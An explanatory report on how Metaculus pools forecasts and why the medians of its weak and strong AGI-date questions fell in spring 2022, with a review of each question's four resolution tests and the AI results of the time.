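# The spring 2022 shifts in Metaculus's AGI date questions and the criteria behind them

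## How Metaculus turns many forecasts into one date

Metaculus is a public website where members forecast future events and software combines their forecasts on each question into one. On two long-running questions, members estimate when someone will first announce an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for an AI system that can handle a broad range of intellectual tasks about as well as a person can. Each question lists tests the system must pass, and one question's tests are easier than the other's. In April and May 2022, the combined date on the easier question moved more than a decade earlier, within weeks of the announcements of three AI systems, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Gato and Google's PaLM. The date on the harder question moved as well.

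The drop can be read as a sound response to the new results, a by-product of who happened to be forecasting that spring, an overdue correction, or movement in a number that has little to do with general AI. Each reading depends on details of how Metaculus produces its dates, some of which a newcomer would not guess.

### Who forecasts, and what they gain

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus. Metaculus notes in its FAQ that Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of disruptive technologies such as AI. Anyone can sign up and submit a probability without credentials, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*. Any logged-in member can also propose a question, which moderators then review and edit.

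Metaculus members state their probabilities directly and can revise them for as long as the question stays open. In a prediction market, by contrast, people buy and sell shares, and the price serves as the forecast. Most Metaculus members are not paid, as a commenter on the forum post *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* pointed out, though some tournaments offer cash prizes. Members earn a score and a place in the rankings. Until late 2023 the main score was a tally of "Metaculus points", according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*; newer measures have since replaced it.

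The points and their successors share one foundation, the logarithmic score. For a yes/no question, it is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Its useful property is that a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting exactly what they believe. Someone who believes that an event has probability p, but reports q, can expect a score of

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

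and this is highest when q equals p. Metaculus illustrates the point with a fair die. Suppose a naive rule simply paid out the probability that a forecaster had put on the actual outcome. Someone forecasting whether the die will show a six would then average 0.72 by honestly reporting 17 per cent, and 0.80 by reporting 5 per cent, so the rule would pay people to exaggerate. Under the logarithmic score the honest report averages −0.45 and the exaggerated one −0.54.

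Because a date question has a continuous range of possible outcomes, the score depends on the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the correct date. A forecast with a tall, narrow peak scores very well if the peak falls on that date and very badly otherwise.

### The two questions

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), here called the weak question, is question 3479 and opened on 18 January 2020. Its full title also requires that the system be "tested, and publicly announced". A commenter on *Metaculus and medians* gave a web address for the question that preserves an earlier wording, with "publicly known" in place of "publicly announced". Under either wording, a laboratory's private success would not count.

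Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), question 5121, opened on 23 August 2020, seven months after the weak question. This report calls it the strong question. Its title now differs from the weak question's only by omitting the word "weakly", but its tests are harder. By the summer of 2025, the weak question had drawn 1,663 forecasters and the strong one 1,741.

Both questions require a single system to pass every test, so a set of specialised programs, one for each test, would not count. The date therefore depends on when the last test is passed and on somebody building one system that passes them all. Suppose a question had four tests and a forecaster gave each a 50 per cent chance of being passed by 2030. If the tests were independent, the chance of all four being passed by then would be about 6 per cent. If one advance would lead to all four being passed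 together, the chance would be 50 per cent. So a forecaster who comes to believe that a single method will pass every test can move the date much earlier without becoming more optimistic about any one test.

A question's resolution criteria are the written conditions for settling it, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract. Only the site's administrators can settle a question, and they follow the text of the criteria as closely as they can, even if a reader might interpret the title differently.

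Members who forecast for the score have little reason to answer either question. Metaculus has scheduled both to stay open until the end of the twenty-second century, and members get no score until a question resolves. The current rules also average each score over the question's full scheduled period, counting the time after an early resolution as zero. If the weak question resolved in 2030, ten years of forecasting would be averaged over 180 years, which would cut a member's score to about an eighteenth of what it would otherwise be. The 2022 points system worked somewhat differently, but members still received points only at resolution. A member who moved their date in April 2022 probably did so more out of interest in the subject, or for the sake of the public forecast, than for points.

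### From a curve to a date

A member answers a date question by drawing a curve over the possible dates that shows how likely they think each stretch of time is. They use sliders to set where the curve peaks and how widely it spreads, and they can combine up to five such curves with different weights. They can also put some probability beyond the end of the range, which here means after about 2200.

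The site combines its members' curves into one and takes three dates from it. The median is the date by which the combined curve gives the event a 50 per cent chance of happening. People quote the median when they say that Metaculus "expects" AGI in a certain year. The lower and upper quartiles are the dates for a 25 and a 75 per cent chance. In August 2025 the strong question had a median of July 2032, a lower quartile of November 2027 and an upper quartile of December 2041. The upper quartile was about twice as far from the median as the lower quartile was, which is typical when an event could come soon but could also take a very long time.

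That long tail is the reason for quoting a median rather than an average. The commenter on *Metaculus and medians* gave the weak question as an example of a forecast where an expected value would be silly. In July 2025 the pool had 1.5 per cent of its probability after 2200. Moving that probability from the year 2200 to the year 3000 would make the average date twelve years later but leave the median, then 2 May 2027, unchanged.

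The median can shift by years, however, when probability moves from distant dates to near ones. An invented forecast made at the start of 2022 might put a 30 per cent chance on AGI within ten years, spread evenly, and one percentage point on each year from 2032 to the end of 2101. Its running total reaches 50 per cent at the start of 2052. If the ten points on 2092 to 2101 move into the first decade and the rest of the forecast stays the same, the total reaches 50 per cent at the start of 2042, ten years earlier.

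| Chance that AGI has arrived | 30% within ten years | 40% within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (lower quartile) | 2030 | 2028 |
| 50% (median) | 2052 | 2042 |
| 75% (upper quartile) | 2077 | 2067 |

The chance of arrival in the next decade has risen from 30 to 40 per cent, a real but modest change. The median has moved by ten years, but the lower quartile has moved by only two because the probability is more concentrated there.

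As a rule of thumb, the median shifts by the amount of probability that crosses it, divided by the probability per year around it. Where the curve is flat, at one percentage point per year, each point that crosses moves the median by a year, while at a steeper five points per year it moves the median by about ten weeks. A distant median can therefore move a decade earlier after a fairly modest change in what forecasters think about the near future, and readers of a headline that gives only the median can't tell whether this happened.

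### Why a few fresh forecasts can move the pool

The site gives newer forecasts more weight when it combines members' curves, a practice known as recency weighting. Metaculus describes the aim as a pooled forecast that responds to big changes in opinion but is fairly insensitive to outliers.

The formula in use around the time of the 2022 drop worked as follows. The site kept only the latest forecast from each member. It ranked these from oldest to newest, so that the oldest had rank 1 and, with N forecasters, the newest had rank N. It gave the forecast at rank n a weight of

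w(n) ∝ e^√n

that is, a weight proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to the square root of the rank. It then combined the weighted forecasts into one community distribution, which for curves most naturally means a weighted average.

With four forecasters, the weights are 2.7, 4.1, 5.7 and 7.4, so the newest forecast has 37 per cent of the total and the oldest has 14 per cent. The weighting favours recent forecasts more strongly on larger questions. With 300 forecasters, the newest forecast has about 160 times the weight of the one at rank 150, and the older half have less than 0.5 per cent of the total weight. The newest 17 have about 41 per cent, and the newest 22 have about half.

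Members summarised this as a rule that roughly √N new forecasts are enough to change the pool substantially on a question with N forecasters. The rule follows from the formula because, near the top of the ranking, moving down √N places lowers the square root of the rank by about one half, which divides the weight by e^½, or roughly 1.6. Most of the weight is therefore within a few multiples of √N places from the top, however many forecasters there are.

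For example, suppose all 300 members start with the first of the two invented forecasts, which gives 30 per cent to the first decade and has a median of 2052. If 17 of them, fewer than 6 per cent, then raise the first decade to 60 per cent and keep one point per year after that, the pooled chance for the decade rises to about 42 per cent. The pooled median moves about twelve years earlier, to late 2039.

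A forecast's weight depends on how many newer forecasts have arrived, not on how many days have passed. An old forecast keeps nearly all its weight through a quiet month but can lose most of it within days in a busy week, even if the forecaster still fully believes it. Every new forecast enters at the top of the ranking, whether it comes from a long-standing member who has reconsidered or someone who joined that morning. The pooled date can therefore shift because of who is forecasting, without anyone changing their mind. Metaculus gives a small example of this composition effect while explaining withdrawals. Alex forecasts 80 per cent on a yes/no question and Bailey 60, for a community forecast of 70. Cedar joins at 20 and the community forecast drops to 60. Bailey then withdraws and it drops to 50, although nobody has revised a forecast.

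Giving recent forecasts more weight has improved accuracy on resolved yes/no questions. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla (2021) compared several ways of pooling the forecasts on 899 such questions from Metaculus, with and without the site's own recency weights. The weighted median had a Brier score of 0.121 and the unweighted median 0.134. (A Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better.) This test cannot show whether recency weights also help on a question about AGI, where the newest forecasts may come from people who read the week's news and could be better informed or merely more excited.

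Members can also see the pooled forecast before they enter their own, except for a period after a question opens, so some of the crowd's agreement is probably imitation. Metaculus explains the wisdom of crowds by saying that individual errors cancel out, provided the whole group is not biased in the same way.

### What has changed since 2022

Metaculus describes the same basic procedure today, which keeps each member's latest forecast, numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest, and weights them by that number. Members can resubmit an unchanged forecast with one click. Metaculus' *Now you can reaffirm your predictions* recommends this as a way to improve the pooled figure, since it makes an old forecast count as a new one. Forecasts also lapse unless members renew them, by default after a tenth of the question's lifetime. This clears out abandoned forecasts on most questions, but a tenth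 of the weak question's lifetime is 18 years, so a forecast from April 2022 could stand until 2040 under the default setting.

The charts need more caution than the formula. *A Massive Rewrite, A Slate of Improvements, and Going Open Source* (Sylvain, 2024) announced a rebuilt site on 7 October 2024, so the line now shown for spring 2022 comes from different software than members used then. The site still counts a withdrawn forecast for the days when it stood, and the redrawn line may well match the old one closely, but on curves as flat as these it could still differ by months or more. Metaculus also published a second figure, the "Metaculus Prediction", which weighted members with a more elaborate model and was retired in November 2024. A loose report of "the Metaculus forecast" could mean either figure. For what members saw in April and May 2022, a number written down at the time is better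 evidence than a chart drawn today.

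## What the two medians did from 2020 to the end of 2022

In 2022, people recorded the medians on a blog, in a newsletter and in forum threads, mostly for the weak question. The longest run of readings is in New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), a blog post that gives the weak question's median eight times between 19 April and 9 December. Its author had learned of the question from Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a newsletter issue in which Scott Alexander reported the April fall. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022), posted six days before that issue, gave the figure for 12 April, and commenters under the post added older ones.

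Fewer people noted the strong question's median. On 20 April 2022, a commenter on Gaensbauer's post *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* gave the medians and quartiles of both questions. Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* gives both medians for June 2022, though it calls them averages. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) gives both for 31 October 2022.

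For the months before April 2022, there are only later accounts. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news article written after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, gives both medians for "a year ago", which is a loose date because the medians moved by years within weeks in spring 2022. The article's median for the weak question, October 2042, agrees with Leong's statement that the date was six years later than 2036 before the fall, so both of its figures probably describe the last days before the drop. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a round figure for 2020.

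Two more entries in the table come from forum comments. In the first, from early April, the commenter reported a move in the AGI median without naming the question. The comment's count of 298 forecasters fits the weak question and rules out the strong one, which still had only 239 in June. The second is a critic's later recollection of what happened around 12 May.

| Date | Announcement | Weak question | Strong question | Source |
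|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | | 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| 2020 | | | about 2070 ("50 years away") | 80,000 Hours |
| August 2020 | | 2032 | | commenter on Leong |
| November 2020 | | 2032 | | another commenter on Leong |
| October 2021 | | 2047 | | commenter on Leong |
| About March 2022 | | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 29 March 2022 | Chinchilla | | | |
| 4 April | PaLM | | | |
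| 6 April | DALL-E 2 | | | |
| Early April, over one week | | 2043, then 2039 | | forum comment |
| 12 April | | 2036 | | Leong |
| By 18 April | | 2033 | | Astral Codex Ten |
| 19 April, about 2 pm | | November 2032 | | New Savanna |
| 19 April, 4:42 pm | | 14 June 2032 | | New Savanna |
| 20 April | | 6 February 2032 | 2045 | New Savanna (weak); commenter on Gaensbauer (strong) |
| 21 April | | 30 January 2032 | | New Savanna |
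| 12 May | Gato | about five years earlier | | forum comment, from memory |
| June | | October 2028 | April 2038 | Transpolitica |
| 19 June | | 9 January 2029 | | New Savanna |
| 22 June | | 5 March 2029 | | New Savanna |
| 3 July | | 21 March 2029 | | New Savanna |
| 31 October | | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 9 December | | 30 October 2027 | | New Savanna |

### The weak question before April 2022

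The weak question's median had already moved a long way before any of these announcements. It began near 2050, when only about 20 people had forecast and a handful could shift it, and fell to 2032 by August 2020. By October 2021 it had risen back to 2047. Alexander called the April 2022 fall "the sharpest correction in the market's two year history". He was probably right about its speed, but the 2020 fall covered more years, over several months.

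Greg Colbourn, commenting on Leong's post, wondered whether the date had moved later in 2021 because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4, the expected successor to its language model GPT-3, and whether forecasters then treated PaLM as equivalent to GPT-4. This is a guess, but it would explain why the date moved later and then earlier.

The weak question's median had also started to move earlier again before Chinchilla appeared. It went from 2047 in October 2021 to 2042 or 2043 just before the April fall, and none of the four announcements in the table can explain that earlier change.

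### Eleven years in about three weeks

DeepMind announced Chinchilla, a language model trained with a more efficient method, on 29 March 2022. Google announced PaLM, a very large language model, on 4 April, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, on 6 April. Over roughly the next two weeks, the weak question's median moved from 2043 to early 2032.

The three announcements came within nine days, and the available readings of the median are too coarse to separate their effects. The first reading that shows a drop covers a whole week in early April. The first with an exact date is from 12 April, six days after DALL-E 2 was announced. No one seems to have recorded the median between announcements.

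Daily readings would not have settled the matter either. Under the square-root rule, a pool of 298 needed about 17 new forecasts to shift substantially. Slightly fewer arrived in the first week of April, so the median on any one day combined reactions from the previous week or so. Forecasters also read papers days after they come out. Someone who moved their date on 8 April may have been responding to Chinchilla, PaLM, all three systems, or the despairing essay about AI risk that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published at the start of the month.

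The median kept falling after the announcements, and about four of the eleven years of the drop came after 12 April. On 19 April, the day after Alexander's newsletter, New Savanna recorded the median at November 2032 at about 2 p.m. and at 14 June 2032 less than three hours later. By 5:30 the next morning it was at 6 February 2032. It had fallen nine months in under sixteen hours, and it moved only one more week over the following day. None of the four announcements was made near that time. The drop could have come from people catching up on the papers or from people who had just heard of the question through the newsletter.

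### Gato and the missing weeks

On 12 May, DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that handles text, images, games and a robot arm. The table has no figure for the median between 21 April and June. Over that gap, the median moved about three years earlier, from 30 January 2032 to 9 January 2029.

The critic's recollection of a fall of about five years around 12 May does not fit this very well. Such a fall from early 2032 would have put the median at about the start of 2027, and it would then have had to rise by almost two years before 19 June. The median did move about ten weeks later between 19 June and 3 July, and Transpolitica's October 2028 would be an earlier point on the same drift if it dates from the first half of June. Recency weighting could also have produced a dip and a recovery, if the people most impressed by Gato forecast first and less impressed forecasters followed. The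 critic may instead have been speaking loosely. The dated readings support a net fall of three years.

The link to a particular announcement is stronger here than in April, because only one of the four announcements falls in the gap. But the gap is 59 days long, and other systems came out that spring, including Flamingo, a DeepMind model that answers questions about pictures.

### The strong question

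The strong question's median fell by more years than the weak question's. It was mid-2057 in about March 2022, if The Decoder's retrospective is right, 2045 on 20 April, and April 2038 in June. It therefore fell about 12 years by 20 April and another seven by June, while the weak question's median fell roughly 11 years and then three.

Years are a poor measure for comparing the shifts in the two medians, because the strong question's forecast was much more spread out. The quartiles from 20 April allow a rough correction.

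| 20 April 2022 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak question | 2026 | 2032 | 2044 |
| Strong question | 2032 | 2045 | 2067 |

The following estimates assume that each pool spread its probability evenly between one quartile and the next. The weak question's old median, October 2042, lies almost nine tenths of the way from its new median, 2032, to its new upper quartile, 2044. The pool on 20 April therefore gave about a 72 per cent chance that weakly general AI would arrive by October 2042, up from 50 per cent a few weeks before. The strong question's old median, mid-2057, lies a little over halfway from its new median, 2045, to its new upper quartile, 2067, so the chance of arrival by mid-2057 rose from 50 to about 64 per cent. By this measure the weak question moved more in April, by 22 percentage points against 14, even though the strong question's median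 date moved further.

The same method works for the weeks around Gato. In June, the median dates were January 2029 on the weak question and April 2038 on the strong one. On 20 April, the weak pool had given about a 37 per cent chance of arrival by January 2029, and the strong pool about a 36 per cent chance by April 2038. Both chances had risen to 50 per cent by June, an increase of about 13 points on the weak question and 14 on the strong one.

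These are estimates from quartiles that the commenter gave only to the year, and they could easily be off by two points either way. The April figure for the strong question also depends on a single value that The Decoder reported retrospectively. Still, the larger gap in April and the near-tie afterwards suggest that the April announcements mattered more for the weak question, and that whatever moved the forecasts between late April and June mattered about equally for both.

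### When the strong question turned

A year later, several people argued over whether the strong question's median had begun to fall before any of these systems appeared. They were responding to *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), posted on 24 March 2023. A commenter, Gabe M, plotted the forecast year against the date of the forecast for the strong question's whole series. The best-fitting straight line fell by 5.5 forecast years per calendar year. If extended, the line would meet the current date in October 2025, when forecasters would be expecting AGI that same day.

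The writer Gwern objected that the points did not look like a straight line, because they drifted upward through 2021 and then dropped steeply from about December 2021. The timing puzzled him, since the obvious causes (Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2, Flamingo and Gato) all came later. Gabe M then fitted a line to the forecasts from 2022 onward. It fell by 16 years per year and put the meeting point at October 31, 2023.

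Another commenter, dsj, doubted that anyone could date the corner to a month, because the series was noisy and some of the dates forecast in early 2022 were later than some forecast in late 2021. If something did happen around December, dsj suggested it might have been chain-of-thought prompting (having a language model write out its reasoning before it answers), which was starting to attract attention then. The commenter also suggested another reading of the plot, in which the date crept up until early 2022, dropped very steeply once, and then stayed roughly flat or declined slowly.

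The dated readings fit that description better. A line that falls by 16 years per year and ends at Halloween 2023 passes through about 2046 in mid-June 2022 and about 2040 at the end of October. The median matched the line in October, but in June it was already at April 2038, about eight years earlier than the line. Most of the fall happened between the start of April and June, and the median then rose by about two years.

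Gwern may still have been right about the turning point. The weak question's median was 2047 in October and had moved four or five years earlier by the end of March, so it turned during the winter. If the strong question's median followed a similar path, it stopped rising around December and fell steeply in April, and both sides of the argument were describing real changes. None of these accounts gives the strong question's peak, so how far its median fell over the winter is unknown.

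The 80,000 Hours figure for 2020 is best treated as a rough indication that the strong question once had a much later median. The article puts the median 50 years away "as recently as 2020", or at about 2070, but its chart caption calls the 50-year figure a mean, which would lie well beyond the median here. If the median had been at 2070 and kept rising through 2021, it would have had to fall by well over a decade before April to reach The Decoder's mid-2057, and the main shift would have come in December. Gabe M's first line makes this unlikely, because it passes through about 2054 in August 2020 and about 2047 at the end of 2021, much too low for a median that stayed at 2070 or later throughout.

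### A level that held

The April fall alone returned the weak question's median to 2032 on 20 April 2022, the same date it had shown in August 2020. The wait was shorter, at less than ten years instead of twelve. Even so, a sceptic in late April could fairly have said that forecasters had reached 2032 before and had then added fifteen years to the median within fourteen months.

This time the date did not drift back. Every reading of the weak question from June to the end of October falls between early 2028 and March 2029. On 1 July, the median AGI date among those Metaculus counted as its top forecasters was June 2030, which the site used to resolve *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020). On 9 December, nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, New Savanna reported the weak question at 30 October 2027 and described this as "more breathing room", although the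 date was seventeen months earlier than in July. The strong question stood at 2040 at the end of October, later than in June but still about seventeen years earlier than before its fall.

Forecasters in a tournament that Hadshar describes gave later dates than the Metaculus forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament, in which 169 people spent four months of 2022 forecasting and debating in teams, with prizes for accuracy and persuasive arguments. Forecasting ended on 31 October, the date of the two Metaculus medians that Hadshar gives. One question used tests that were harder than the weak question's and easier than the strong question's, so a Metaculus pool would presumably have put it between 2028 and 2040. The median was 2060 among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate shorter-range forecasts, and 2046 among subject experts. Some teams gave the recent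 shift of other AI forecasts to earlier dates as one reason for expecting an earlier date themselves.

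## Why the new models counted toward the weak question's four tests

Some of the tournament teams expected AGI earlier partly because other people's forecasts had moved. Forecasters on the weak question had a more direct reason to move their dates earlier. Its resolution criteria name four tests, so anyone who goes by the criteria rather than the title is estimating when one system will pass all four. PaLM made the tests that depend on language look closer to being passed. Gato showed that a laboratory would train a single network on both language and video games, which at least one forecaster had doubted.

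Two observers disagreed that spring about how close AI was to passing the four tests, and each was right about some of them. On 12 April 2022, in a comment under Leong's post, Ryan Carey called the tasks "already almost solved". Within a week, Alexander described them as "advanced stuff AI can't do yet", in a passage that New Savanna quoted.

### What the criteria required

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, an early copy of the question page, defines the system by four abilities. One piece of software must be able to:

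- fool judges reliably in a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, where they exchange typed messages with a program and a person and try to tell which is which;
- score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in reading, such as the WinoGrande set or a comparable one on which people score above 90 per cent;
- reach the 75th percentile of that year's human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, in a version from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
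- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 of its rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The tests are worded the same in copies of the text from before and after the title changed, so forecasters in spring 2022 faced the same list. The page describes all four as easy for a typical college-educated person. That understates the difficulty of the SAT test, since three quarters of the students who take the exam score below the required mark (600 out of 800 in 2016).

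Metaculus also requires a unified system, integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays a game. Metaculus says this requirement is meant to exclude a product "cobbled together" from separate programs, not to add a test of introspection.

A system can settle the question if someone demonstrates it passing the four tests, or if its developers state, confidently and credibly, that it could pass them. A laboratory with a very capable system could therefore settle the question without publishing a score on any of the tests. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. The answer is the date on which the system and its capabilities first appeared in a public talk, press release or paper, even if the judges rule much later. So forecasters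 had to estimate when someone would announce a system that could pass all four tests, and could ignore how long a dispute might last.

### When the wording changed

When the question opened in January 2020, it was about the first "Artificial General Intelligence system". A companion question from July 2020, which Metaculus used to record what its top forecasters expected two years later, still had "Artificial General Intelligence" in its title. By 18 April 2022, Alexander was calling the subject "Weakly general AI", and two days later the commenter on Gaensbauer's post gave the title as "Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known".

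The change therefore came before 18 April 2022, perhaps only days before. On 12 April Leong wrote that Metaculus was predicting when the first "AGI" would become "publicly known". If he was copying the title, the question was renamed while its forecast date was falling fastest, but he may equally have been using the familiar word out of habit. The switch from "publicly known" to "publicly announced" came later, if the commenter copied the title accurately on 20 April. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) had the newer wording in October 2025, when the question was still open. (The site gives only the author's first name, but he is presumably the co-founder Anthony Aguirre.) The definition in the body of the text also changed, from "an artificial general intelligence" to "AI system".

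None of this made the tests easier. The early page already included the caveat that its definition set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than a separate Metaculus question, which used an adversarial test of whether a machine could match human intelligence. The new name gave forecasters a reason to move their dates only if they had read the title and not the criteria, because "weakly general" sounds like something that could arrive sooner. A renaming in mid-April would have pushed those forecasters in the same direction as the news. Leong acknowledged in a footnote that the criteria were not quite what people usually mean by AGI, and Carey warned readers in a comment to be careful with them, so people were at least discussing the gap between the title and the tests while the date was falling.

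### Sentences with a missing word

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve by common sense. In "The cup did not fit in the box because it was too big", the word "it" means the cup. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the box. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a program needs either some information about cups and boxes or a shortcut to resolve the pronoun.

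A program had reached 90 per cent on the original set of such sentences before the weak question opened. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a much larger set, with a blank to fill in place of the pronoun, and reported that RoBERTa, an existing language model, scored 90.1 per cent on the old sentences after training on the new ones. RoBERTa scored only 79.1 per cent on the new set, according to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), while people scored 94 per cent, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). Without the word "robust" in the criteria, a program would therefore have met this test in 2019.

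There has been some argument about how robust WinoGrande is. *Back to Square One* (2021) looked at pairs of near-identical sentences with opposite answers, like the two about the cup, and gave a model credit only if it got both right. Guessing would get 25 per cent of pairs right. A model that never saw the two possible answers still got 40 per cent right on the old set, so the wording alone revealed a good deal about the answers. On WinoGrande it got 31 per cent, closer to chance but still a little above it.

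Under the same paired scoring, a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande fell from 78.3 per cent to about 65. The drop is less bad than it looks, because a model that is right 78.3 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, would get both halves of a pair right only about 61 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, people who are right 94 per cent of the time would score about 88 per cent. That misses the question's threshold, and the question excludes any set on which people score below 90 per cent, so ordinary accuracy is the more natural reading of the test.

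By early 2022, larger models trained on WinoGrande's own examples had passed 90 per cent, so Carey's description was fair for a specialised program. Google reported a lower score for PaLM, about 85 per cent, after showing it five worked examples. But PaLM had no special training for this test, and the same network could translate, write code and answer history questions. Because the question requires one system to pass every test, 85 per cent from a general model arguably counted for more than 90 from a narrow one. It was still short of the mark, and further progress was slow. *WinoWhat* gives 87.5 per cent for GPT-4, which OpenAI released a year later.

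### Exam pages and suspicious judges

The SAT test was further off. No one seems to have published a score on a full SAT mathematics section from page images before April 2022. PaLM's closest result was on arithmetic word problems written for children of about 9 to 12. Google reported that PaLM solved 58 per cent of them when it wrote out its steps, compared with an average of about 60 per cent for the children. The previous best was 55 per cent, so the gain was small, and the problems were much easier than the SAT's. A sceptic could have seen little progress towards the SAT test in this result.

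After being shown a few worked solutions, PaLM solved problems in written steps, and it did this much better than smaller versions of the same model. A forecaster could reasonably extend that trend to harder problems, especially since Chinchilla had just shown that laboratories could train more capable models with the same amount of computation. The criteria also allow training on any other math problems, as long as they are distinct from SAT exams.

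Nothing PaLM could do would have met two of the conditions. The test requires reading images of the exam pages, including graphs and geometric figures, but PaLM read only text. Its developers would also have had to know that their training data held fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers who train on a large scrape of the web may collect dozens of past papers without noticing. This condition concerns record-keeping more than ability, but a strict judge could disqualify a very good system because of it.

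The evidence was even weaker for the Turing test. Hugh Loebner, an American inventor, set up an annual contest for chat programs, with a silver medal for any that could pass for human in text alone. No program ever won that medal. The criteria require only a test "of the type" that would win it, so the contest itself does not have to be held.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) makes a good case that this is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. WinoGrande's sentences are fixed, but a judge who fails to catch a program with one trick can try another. A judge can also exploit a single lapse, such as forgetting a remark made ten minutes earlier. PaLM's scores measured its average accuracy on fixed sets of questions, so they were little evidence of how it would do against someone looking for its worst answer.

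So PaLM passed none of the three tests that depend on language, but it could still be a sound reason for an earlier date, because the date depends on whichever test is passed last. A forecaster who expected that to be a language test, and who had thought in 2021 that a convincing conversation partner was twenty years off, now had evidence that general language ability was improving with scale and had not yet levelled out. On the estimate from the April quartiles, the pool's chance of an announcement by October 2042 rose from 50 to about 72 per cent. That rise is not extreme for such a forecaster, but PaLM gave no reason to move to someone who expected the video game to come last.

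### Twenty-four rooms in a hundred hours

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through a pyramid of rooms. Just to leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to unlock a door. The game is hard for programs that learn by trial and error because they repeat whatever earned them points, and points here are so rare that a program can play for days without earning any.

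*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) got round this by giving a program a bonus for reaching situations it had rarely seen. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) steered a program toward actions it had seldom tried by assuming they would turn out well. *Go-Explore* (2019) had the program record places it had reached, return to one of them and explore onward from there.

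By 2020, programs could play the game well. *First return, then explore* (2020) reported that a later version of Go-Explore could beat the human world record of 1.2 million points by a wide margin. To measure scores that high, the researchers first had to fix the game software, which treated passing one million points as losing a million.

However, the weak question limits the system to learning from 100 hours of play, and most researchers gave their programs far more. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. *Optimistic Exploration* puts the usual training run at 200 million frames, or about 926 hours. *TopoExplore* (2026) reran Go-Explore and measured how long it took to reach the last of the 24 rooms, so its figure is the closest to the test as written.

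| Method | Result | Frames | Hours of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weak question's limit | all 24 rooms | 21.6 million | 100 |
| No bonus, in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* | 2 rooms | 50 million | 231 |
| Bonus for rare situations, same source | 15 rooms | 50 million | 231 |
| *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* | 12 rooms | 50 million | 231 |
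| *Go-Explore* | first level finished in 57% of runs | 1.2 billion | 5,556 |
| Go-Explore, as rerun in *TopoExplore* | all 24 rooms in 62% of runs | 42 million (median of those runs) | 194 |

By the last row's figures, Go-Explore, a method from 2019, needed about twice the allowance, and more than a third of its runs never reached the last room. It may also have broken the criteria, because in its original form it jumps straight back to a saved position in the emulator, which a player with standard controls cannot do.

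Forecasters in 2022 did not have the 2026 measurement, but they could see that programs had mastered the game, that nobody had explored all of it within 100 hours, and that few researchers had been trying to meet that limit. They could reasonably have expected a laboratory that cared about the limit to meet it within some years, but they could not have been sure, and nothing announced in April 2022 was relevant to that expectation.

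### What Gato added

DeepMind's paper *A Generalist Agent* (2022) described Gato, a network trained on 604 distinct tasks. Gato used the same weights, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, for every task.

DeepMind trained Gato with a method taken from language models. It turned all the training data into sequences of tokens, the small units in which a language model reads and writes, and trained the network to continue them. A token could stand for a piece of a word, a patch of a picture, a button press or the force on a robot's joint. For the games and robots, the sequences were recordings of other agents, mostly specialised programs that had already learned the task. Gato learned to do what the recorded agent had done next, without practising the tasks itself during training.

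To have Gato play a game, DeepMind feeds it the current screen as tokens, reads its next tokens as a button press, sends that to the game and repeats the cycle with the new screen. The network's memory in this loop is 1,024 tokens (DeepMind, 2022). Each screen takes up many tokens, so the memory covers only a short stretch of play, which is a handicap in a game where the player must remember which rooms they have already visited.

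Gato scored more than half the expert's score on over 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat human players on 23 Atari games, but Montezuma's Revenge was not among them, and the paper discusses no result on it. The agents that supplied the Atari recordings had trained for 200 million steps per game, at least nine times what the weak question allowed.

Gato was poor at conversation, and the paper calls its dialogue "rudimentary". In one sample exchange, it correctly names the capital of France but, when asked for a poem, answers that it doesn't know exactly what to write. It had 1.2 billion parameters (weights), compared with PaLM's 540 billion, because DeepMind wanted it small enough to control a robot in real time. The paper leaves combining PaLM's kind of skill with language and Gato's kind of skill with actions to future work.

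Gato made almost no progress on the four tests individually. It could not have passed the Turing test, had no reported score on SAT mathematics, and made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge. It was relevant because the question required a single unified system to pass all four tests.

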